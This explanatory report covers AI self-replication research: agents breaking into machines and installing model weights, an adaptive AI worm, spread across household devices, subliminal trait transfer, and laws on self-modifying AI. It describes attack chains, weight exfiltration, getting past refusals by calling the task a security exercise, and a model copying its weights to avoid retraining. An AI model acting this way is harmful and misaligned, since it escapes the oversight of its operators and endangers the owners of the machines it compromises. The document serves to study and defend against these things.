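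Air and colleagues, who work with the security lab Palisade Research, added the step of breaking in. They gave each agent the address of a target machine, general tools and a prompt telling it to break in, find login details and install a copy. The target had suitable GPUs, login details stored where an intruder could reach them, and a web application with one easy flaw and no further defences. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the machine, transfer the weights and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

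The best-known result is a rise from 6% to 81% between two versions of Claude released nine months apart. Anthropic hosts Claude, so these agents had no access to their own weights, and the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead.

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
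| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

All three versions took control of the target almost every time, so all the improvement came from moving a large model and getting it to run. This is ordinary system administration, and earlier models had been bad at it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which models handled computing providers' websites well but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. These targets were too easy to measure hacking skill, so the rise to 81% is not evidence that Claude became better at hacking.

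The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and produced a working copy in 33% of the rest, or 15% of all runs. Refusals offer limited protection. Air and colleagues found that presenting the task as a security exercise could get around the Qwen models' frequent refusals.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in copying its own weights in 19% of the runs it did not refuse, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre GPU, did so in 33%. These rates matter more than Claude's for continued spread, because a copy that Claude installs runs on Qwen and is therefore only as likely as Qwen to install another.

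To test longer chains, the researchers saved successful copies and had them attack new targets. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second machine and 6% at the third. Multiplying these rates by the rate for the first machine gives about a 0.1% chance that a single unattended attempt would get through all three. One chain did complete without help. After one prompt, an agent on Qwen3.6-27B in Canada led to working copies in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

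A low success rate is only partly reassuring, because an agent can keep trying. Since R = c × p, a rate of 19% is enough for growth if each copy finds six suitable machines before someone stops it. Air and colleagues think finding machines with enough GPUs and weak enough security is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Palisade's public simulator removes this obstacle by assuming an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the simulator projected 13,000 copies within twelve hours for Opus, a figure the researchers call an upper limit.

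### A worm that works out its own attacks

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms have so far carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop one by fixing the flaws it used. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from the University of Toronto and partner institutions tested whether a worm could instead work out a new attack for each machine.

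The researchers gave an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single GPU, an elaborate scaffold that divided an attack into phases, recorded discoveries, packaged common sequences of actions as tools, and provided guidance on security testing when the model needed it. They also set up an isolated network of 33 machines, planted common flaws in them, and started the worm on one. The model examined the other machines, chose how to attack them, and used the tools to launch copies of the worm.

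In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain had seven generations. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the model's weights there. Weaker machines, such as smart devices, received only the scaffold and sent their requests to an infected machine with a GPU. The worm therefore never needed an account that a company could close.

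The worm also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. This weakens the protection owners get from patching, because a worm can learn what to attack from the same advisories that owners use to learn what to repair.

The result shows that a small model with a good scaffold can keep spreading through a weakly defended network, but it is weaker evidence about a well-run one. On the other hand, Guan and colleagues left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and a real attacker could add them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that dividing up the network, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching would still cut the worm's routes.

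Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet, like white blood cells. If these agents ran on machines that their makers did not own, they would raise the same control problem, and their makers would need a reliable way to stop them.

### Cheap household devices

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether copies of an AI model could run on cheap household devices instead of data-centre hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, managed to set up the software for running a model on eight of the nine types of unfamiliar hardware it tried.

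Separately, the researchers split a larger model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about one word every three seconds.

The researchers simulated eight Android devices, each with a debugging port that required no password, then placed an agent on one device and gave it the goal of spreading. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. With 744 billion parameters, GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

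The devices could therefore run only models that were too small to spread reliably. Anthropic projects that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could become capable enough to do so by the end of 2026. It bases this on past growth in a general capability index, which may be a poor guide to progress on a single task. Such progress can be irregular. For example, Claude's success rate rose by 10 percentage points between the first two versions and by 65 between the next two.

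Even a very large outbreak would have little computing power. The Kimwolf network included more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, which together would produce about as much output as 40 data-centre GPUs.

However, copies might improve as they spread. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Qwen3.5-9B's success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation when agents read notes left by earlier ones, even though its weights had not changed. An operator could make such notes pass through an admission gate in its own fleet, but not on other people's devices. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that giving Qwen advice from Opus 4.8, a larger and stronger model,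 made no measurable difference.

### Whether "self-replicating" is the right word

Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself in Anthropic's experiment, because it installed a different, much smaller model. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, criticised Anthropic's warning in a post quoted in Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026). He pointed out that the researchers had deliberately left the ports open and that the capable model ran elsewhere, and concluded that the experiment was not yet evidence of AI worms spreading in the real world.

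The objection to the word applies to Anthropic's experiment and to Palisade's runs with Claude and GPT, in which one model installed another. It does not apply to the Qwen chains or the Toronto worm, where the copies included the weights of the model doing the work.

All of these studies can be criticised for using easy targets, and the researchers largely accept this. Anthropic calls its result an upper bound on real-world success, in a passage quoted by La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets lacked firewalls and intrusion detection, and that real web applications rarely store login details for the machine itself. They argue that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other work is already improving models' ability to break in.

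The experiments also measured what models can do when told to spread, not whether they would choose to. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also cite an experiment by Greenblatt, Denison and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. A model could cause harm without choosing to spread, though, because a criminal could instruct it to.

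### Keeping the weights from leaving

An agent that reaches its model only by sending text requests cannot read the model's weights unless it breaks into the system that hosts them. For this reason, Claude had to install Qwen instead of its own model in Palisade's tests. A fleet operator who hosts a model can create the same separation by storing the weights on machines where agents cannot run commands and by limiting which people and programs can read the files.

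If an intruder or an agent gets to the weights anyway, a cap on outbound data can slow the theft. The transfer time is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for a server's connection, the 119 GB file takes

119 × 8 = 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes.

If the operator lets the machines that hold the weights send out only 1 GB per day, the same file takes 119 days to send. This cap and the times in the table for other sizes are illustrative.

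| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 GB per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text files that define an OpenClaw agent | 50 KB | Less than a millisecond | About 4 seconds |
| Weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 119 days |
| Weights of GLM-5.2 | Over 1 TB | Over 2 hours | Over 2.7 years |

The cap has to cover all the machines together. If ten machines held the weights and each could send 1 GB per day, a thief could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in 12 days. Compressing the weights to half their size, at some loss of quality, would cut that to 6 days. The operator also has to set the cap high enough for legitimate traffic. A service that sends a million 2 KB answers a day needs 2 GB a day for those alone.

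A cap on outbound transfers only delays a leak, so someone has to look for the leak in the meantime. Security experts pointed out in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that large transfers are conspicuous on a monitored network. A cap does not stop an agent that copies only its scaffold or instructions, because these files are small.

The measure does not work for openly released weights. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent, without being prompted to, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often. The 119 GB then travels directly from Hugging Face to the target, and the operator's outbound connection carries only a short command. The developer of an open-weight model also can't recall copies already downloaded, and anyone who has one can remove its safety training by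 training it further.

### Making other machines harder to use

When the weights are already public, containment depends on securing the machines that might run them. In the threshold model, each machine an owner secures leaves a copy with one fewer contact. A measure as simple as a password on the debugging port would have closed the route that GLM-5.2 used.

Organisations have to patch quickly to protect themselves against a worm that reads security advisories. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited had been available for months before the worm disrupted Britain's health service in 2017. An AI worm could exploit a flaw within days of its publication, and many organisations take longer than that to patch.

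Computing providers could check who rents their GPUs and look for signs of copying, such as large transfers, new model servers and scans of other machines. Air and colleagues caution that large transfers and new model servers are routine at companies that work with AI. In their tests, a copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to install, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. Identity checks would need to involve more than an online form, because AISI found that models were already good at using providers' websites. If copies are in several countries, as in Palisade's longest chain, there may be no single authority with the power to order all the providers to act.

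Internet providers can help with household devices by quarantining infected customers. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that quarantine removed 92% of infections by Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices, within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If owners clean devices at a steady rate, an infection lasts 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without notification. Dividing these durations by the time a copy needs to set up another gives a rough value for R. Anthropic estimates that setting up another copy on its TV boxes takes 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B.

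| Time to set up a new copy | R without notification | R with quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| 51 hours | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 71 hours | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 150 hours | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Quarantine alone would stop only the slowest of these. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every attempt succeeds, that vulnerable devices never run out and that one device is enough for a copy (Gemma needed 15). But faster devices would shorten the set-up time and raise R. Combining measures works better, as it does inside a fleet. If stronger passwords also blocked half the attempts, R for a copy that needs 71 hours would fall from 1.9 to about 0.94.

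## Inheritance through shared models and training data

Many AI systems can misbehave in the same way without any contact, because they run the same model or because a developer trained one model on another's output. Passwords, patches and quarantine work by stopping something from travelling between machines, so they would not prevent this. Nor would locking every agent's files and blocking every message between agents.

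### One fault in 99 copies

Suppose each of the 99 agents in the fleet has a 1% chance of having a certain fault, such as a tendency to skip any security scan that times out. Their faults would be independent if the agents ran on unrelated models, but if they all run on one model, either all of them have the fault or none does.

| | Independent faults | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty agents | 0.99 | 0.99 |
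| Chance of at least one faulty agent | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 99 are faulty | 1 in 10¹⁹⁸ | 1% |

If faults are independent, the operator should expect about one faulty agent, and isolation protects the other 98. Isolation cannot reduce the number of faulty agents when they all share a fault, because each would skip the scan the first time it timed out, even in a sealed sandbox. It would still prevent them from pooling stolen passwords or dividing up an attack, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. To contain the fault itself, the operator needs a control that doesn't depend on the agents' judgement, such as a release system that rejects unscanned software.

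A shared fault is easier to fix in one respect, because the operator can study it in a single copy and then replace the model everywhere. It is also easy to mistake for a fault that spread from one agent to another, because agents run into slow scans on different days.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Most groups of models fall between these two extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

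Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies. An operator who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are easy to mistake for the right one. The tests also measured knowledge, but models can still differ widely in behaviour, as they did in the mind virus experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

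### Learning a trait from unrelated data

A fault can also pass from one model to another through training data. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the data seem to have nothing to do with the fault, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their main experiment, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated, works as follows:

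1. The researchers give one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait. For example, its system prompt may tell it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher produces data for an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of random numbers.
3. A filter discards anything that refers to the trait. For number lists, it keeps only correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining data, without showing it the teacher's system prompt.
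5. They ask the student neutral questions, such as which animal it likes best.

As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained a second student the same way on numbers from a model without the trait. Students of a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too, while the controls did not. The researchers also tested code and written-out reasoning as training data, and misaligned behaviour as a trait.

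The replication confirmed the main result, but the effect varied greatly by trait and model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

Preferences like these are harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) showed that a tendency to cheat can also pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers. The researchers steered a teacher model to hack a chess program instead of playing fairly, then trained student models on number lists it generated. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for controls. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever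 a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names, although its training data contained no names or French.

The chess students learned from the probabilities their teachers gave to each possible next piece of text. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone. Students usually fell well short of their teachers.

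These results matter to an operator who trains the next model on records of the fleet's work. Even if the operator removed every session in which an agent skipped the scan, the remaining sessions might still pass on the habit. This is uncertain because the researchers instilled the traits deliberately, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that traits that arise naturally may transfer differently.

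### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for the effect, which assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights. Suppose that the teacher acquires its trait through one small change to its weights, Δ. The student then takes one training step towards the teacher's answer to an unrelated question:

1. The change Δ shifts the teacher's answer by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each weight affects that answer.
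2. The student starts with the same weights, so it has the same *J*. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, which moves the student by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the step size.
3. The overlap between the two movements is Δ · *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η*|*J*Δ|². This is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative.

To a first approximation, the student's step therefore never takes it away from the trait, whatever the question was.

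A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates this. Both weights start at 1, the model's liking for owls is *a* + *b*, and its answer to a number question is 3*a* − *b*. Raising both of the teacher's weights to 1.1 raises its liking for owls and its answer from 2 to 2.2 each. A student trained only to answer 2.2 ends up with weights of 1.06 and 0.98, so its liking for owls rises to 2.04.

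A different model might compute its answer as 4 + *a* − 3*b*. It also starts at 2, but it reaches 2.2 with weights of 1.02 and 0.94. Its liking for owls falls to 1.96, so it learns the same answer without the trait.

The argument covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs for images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of digits, compared with about 10% by chance. When they removed the part of each training step that pointed towards digit recognition, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, although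 it copied the extra outputs just as well.

A student model that copies only a teacher's ordinary answers may inherit only part of the teacher's faults. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students copy only its answers about digits. One simple type of conventional network picked up about 41% as much of the confusion as its teacher, and another conventional type picked up almost none.

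### How strict the condition is

According to Dubiński and colleagues, the original experiments found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined the condition for transfer more closely, using small models whose training history is public. They counted how often a student became more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal.

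| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these rates are well above chance, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting point, but it is usually much weaker without one. One exception was a student that shared neither property with its teacher and still gained 61 points.

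Researchers also disagree about how often the effect would occur in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a similar gap using about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student with all its weights trained named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA add-on.

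LoRA makes transfer much stronger but is not its only cause. Feng and colleagues also strengthened it with other methods that restrict how a model changes, and with more data. Tang and colleagues saw transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights. A developer who avoids LoRA spends more on training and may still see transfer if the dataset is large enough.

### Hidden influence between agents

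The same kind of link between a number and a trait can affect agents as they talk, without training. In *Thought Virus* (2026), Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues looked for three-digit numbers that made a model favour a certain animal. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613, for example, made it more likely to name lions. The researchers gave such an instruction to the first of six agents in a chain and asked it to spread its love of the number. Each agent then wrote to the next, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

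Averaged over ten numbers linked to lions, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as the model normally did, and the last agent 3.1 times as often. Some of this increase came from talking about numbers at all. Relative to conversations about random numbers, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often and the last agent 2.1 times as often. The strongest numbers still had a statistically significant effect on the last agent for only three of ten animals.

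Weckbecker and colleagues also tested truthfulness in a chain of three agents. Numbers chosen to make the model more or less truthful changed the last agent's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average. The effect was real but tiny, and far weaker than that of the overt messages in the mind virus experiments.

A filter for suspicious content would miss a favourite number. A fixed message format would probably work better, because it leaves agents no room to discuss their favourite numbers. The link between 613 and lions is also specific to one model, so an agent on another model might adopt the number without the preference for lions.

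### Recording where training data came from

Since transfer is strongest between copies of one model, a developer needs to know which model wrote each piece of training data. A useful record would include the model's version, base model and system prompt. If the model later proved faulty, the developer could find every model trained on its output. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) warns that without such records, it may be impossible to trace a failure to a single source.

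The records need little storage, since labels for ten million sessions would take up 1 GB at 100 bytes each. Acting on them is harder, because the developer may have to discard useful data and retrain from an earlier version. Text from the internet usually has no reliable record of which model, if any, wrote it. None of these experiments tested whether records prevent transfer, so the case for keeping records is inferred from the role of the shared starting model.

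### Filtering

Filters can remove explicit references to a trait, but the experiments used data that had already passed such filters. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing.

A developer could instead try to scramble the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. However, when Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw that kept only the overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of small models. Shuffling would also make code useless, and paraphrasing requires running another model over the whole dataset.

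Paraphrasing also failed against a related attack that uses ordinary written answers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack survived eleven defences applied to the data and worked between different model families. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found subtle traces of the preference that people and models could often spot by reading the answers. Better filters might therefore catch some of this data, but a developer can't rely on them alone.

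### Testing before release

A developer can test a student model for unwanted traits, but the results can depend on the system prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' student models named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the system prompt used in its training and in 0.9% under another. In a fleet where every agent has its own instruction file, a fault might therefore appear in some agents but not others, so the developer should test with the actual files.

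Feng and colleagues found that direct questions can miss most of the transfer, because some student models gave their own name when asked for their favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's animal in stories. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that testing only for the teacher's known trait can miss changes in other traits.

Faults that need a trigger are even harder to detect. Suppose a trigger appears in one test prompt in 1,000 and the fault then shows 23.5% of the time, as in the French experiment. A test with 1,000 prompts would miss the fault about 79% of the time, and one with 10,000 prompts would miss it about 10% of the time. The most informative comparison is with a control model trained on data from a clean teacher, but this roughly doubles the training cost.

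### Using different base models

Of these measures, only changing the base model addresses both shared faults and hidden transfer. If the operator divided the fleet into nine groups of 11, each on a different model with an independent 1% chance of the fault, the chance that all 99 agents had it would fall from 1% to 1 in 10¹⁸. The chance that at least one group had it would rise to 8.6%, so failures would be more frequent but would usually affect only 11 agents.

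The benefit shrinks quickly if the models share flaws. If a tenth of that 1% came from a flaw common to all nine, the chance of a fault in the whole fleet would be about 0.1%. The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured make some overlap likely, but their figures don't translate directly into a rate of shared unsafe behaviour. The operator also has to check that the models really differ, since two companies may build on the same open-weight base.

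Running nine models requires nine sets of safety tests, prompts and updates, and some groups would have to use a weaker model. An operator for whom this is impractical could use a second model only to review proposed changes. If the agent and the reviewer each miss 10% of unsafe changes, both miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones, in which case the reviewer adds nothing. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves, particularly when both models came from the same company. Before relying on a reviewer, the operator should therefore test it on unsafe changes that the fleet's own model has already approved.

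## Laws, agreements and company rules

An operator who skips such tests saves time and money, but customers or strangers may suffer the consequences. Governments can correct this by making some limits compulsory. Lawmakers mostly wrote the existing rules for other problems, such as products that change after approval or models that become dangerously capable, so a rule's exact wording determines whether it covers an agent that rewrites its own files or passes a skill to other agents.

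### Products that change after approval

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, in fields such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets requirements such as risk management, human oversight and robustness.

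A system that keeps changing may stop matching the version that passed its initial assessment, so Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes this as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Article 43* (European Commission) requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the system stays with the same user.

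Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after release does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which helps to interpret the article, describes such learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. It lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment.

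The exception covers only changes that meet rules the provider wrote down before release. Regular retraining on one kind of data fits this requirement well, but an agent that may write itself any skill does not, because nobody can describe those skills in advance. The provider could instead list the kinds of skill the agent may write and the tests each must pass, though it is unclear from the article whether such a list would be specific enough.

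For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself. Only biometric systems may need an outside body to assess them, and a provider can avoid this by fully applying the official standards. A company selling a self-modifying hiring agent would therefore usually be the first to judge whether its own product had changed too much.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. It postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

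Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider could therefore keep an old product outside the rules by leaving its design alone. A provider whose agent can redesign itself might lose this exemption unintentionally.

### Feedback loops and faults from other systems

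Two provisions in the European Commission's *Article 15* come closest to addressing self-modification and spread. The first requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. For example, a hiring system might learn from its own past shortlists and keep giving low scores to a group it once underrated.

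An agent that learns from its own successful sessions creates the same kind of loop. But the article refers to "possibly biased outputs", and a habit of skipping security scans may not count as bias. A regulator could more easily argue that the second provision covers that habit, because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with other systems.

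This second provision puts the duty on the provider of the system that receives the fault. It does not limit what another system may send. In the fleet of 99, it would support a check on incoming skills but not a cap on how many agents a new skill may reach.

A provider might also want information from whoever wrote a skill. The Act requires suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will give. The amended article exempts anyone who offers tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. Many people who write skills for a public library would probably be exempt, so the provider would have to examine their skills without their help.

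Recall also depends on companies telling the original provider when they modify its system. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require this. Without such notice, a provider that later finds a dangerous flaw may not know which modified versions contain it.

### A hospital system inside and outside its plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles the same problem for medical devices with a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change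 Control Plan*, in August 2025. According to the National Law Review, it issued an earlier version in December 2024.

Schnurr gives the example of a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications within 30 days of an operation. Doctors use the score to plan surgery. Suppose the system's plan allows the manufacturer to recalibrate the score four times a year, using the same kinds of patient records. The share of high-risk patients that the system detects must not fall more than 2 percentage points below the originally approved level in any age group.

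| Proposed update | Patients over 75: high-risk cases detected | Other patients: high-risk cases detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally approved version | 80% | 84% | |
| Recalibration on newer records | 86% | 83% | Inside the plan |
| Recalibration on a different set of newer records | 88% | 79% | The right kind of change, but it fails the test |
| New version that also reads doctors' notes and recommends whether to operate | 90% | 90% | Outside the plan |

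The manufacturer can release the first recalibration. The second falls 5 points below the baseline for the limit in younger patients, so the plan does not cover it. The last version is the most accurate, but it uses a new kind of input and gives treatment advice, which changes its purpose. It would need a new conformity assessment in the EU and very likely a new submission in the US. The approval covers a particular purpose and a known set of inputs, so better accuracy is not a substitute for a new review.

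The example plan compares every version with the original, so small losses cannot add up unnoticed from one update to the next. Schnurr suggests regulators might periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though he also wants routine updates to be exempt from new assessments. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules for updates.

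An update that stays within its plan can still cause problems in other systems. In Schnurr's hospital, other systems use the risk score to adjust advice on anaesthetics and to set the sensitivity of a ward alarm. Suppose the original version put 200 of 1,000 patients in the high-risk class and the recalibrated one puts 150 there. At least 50 patients then get a less sensitive alarm, although the alarm system itself has not changed. The new classification may be right, but nobody has tested the alarm with it.

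Approving each system separately can miss such effects, just as testing two groups of agents separately can miss an outbreak that moves between them. Schnurr points out that in a chain like this, it is unclear where the substantial modification took place and who should be held responsible for it. The hospital is best placed to notice these effects because it can test the whole chain before accepting an update to any part.

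### Agents without an approved purpose

Applying the rules on modification requires an original, assessed version of the system for comparison. General-purpose systems usually have no such version, because nobody has assessed them for a particular high-risk use. These rules would probably not cover the fleet of 99 coding agents unless its operator used it for a purpose listed in Annex III or as part of a regulated product.

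A company that deliberately turns a general-purpose system into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The law is less clear when nobody makes that decision. Schnurr describes staff who start using an office assistant to compare job candidates, and agents that enter a high-risk field on their own while pursuing a broader task. He considers the existing article poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

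This gap matters more when agents can modify themselves. A personal agent asked to help fill a vacancy might write itself a skill for ranking job applicants, then reuse it for every later vacancy. That skill would change what the agent is used for more than a new model would. Schnurr's list of changes that may affect a high-risk system's risk includes added tools, agent scaffolding, new system prompts and altered filters. Regulators who adopted such a list would cover the scaffold as well as the weights, but they would still have to decide who is responsible for an edit that no person requested.

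### Rules for developers of the most capable models

Other rules apply to the developer of a powerful model, whatever its customers use it for. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must assess the risk of losing control of a model. They must consider whether it can copy or improve itself or alter the environment it runs in, and whether it tends to collude with other AI systems. They must also protect the weights from theft by the model itself and report any such theft within five days.

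The Code requires developers to assess and reduce these risks, but it does not forbid an agent to edit its instruction file. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must still meet the AI Act's underlying duties. The European Union noted in the Digital Omnibus that such codes have limited legal effect and that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One type of incident the law covers is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The framework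 must also cover models that the developer uses only internally and that might get around its oversight.

Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The scan-skipping habit would almost certainly not qualify, even if it spread through all 99 agents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires reports within 72 hours.

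OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have frameworks, which usually treat self-improvement as AI systems doing AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two thresholds. A model would reach "High" if it helped each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. It would reach "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research, for instance if a generation's worth of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The 2025 frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

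These thresholds measure what a model can do, so a model may reach one before any agent has changed itself. A weak model can also save a harmful skill without approaching any of them. The companies write, apply and revise these frameworks themselves, but SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not follow its own published framework.

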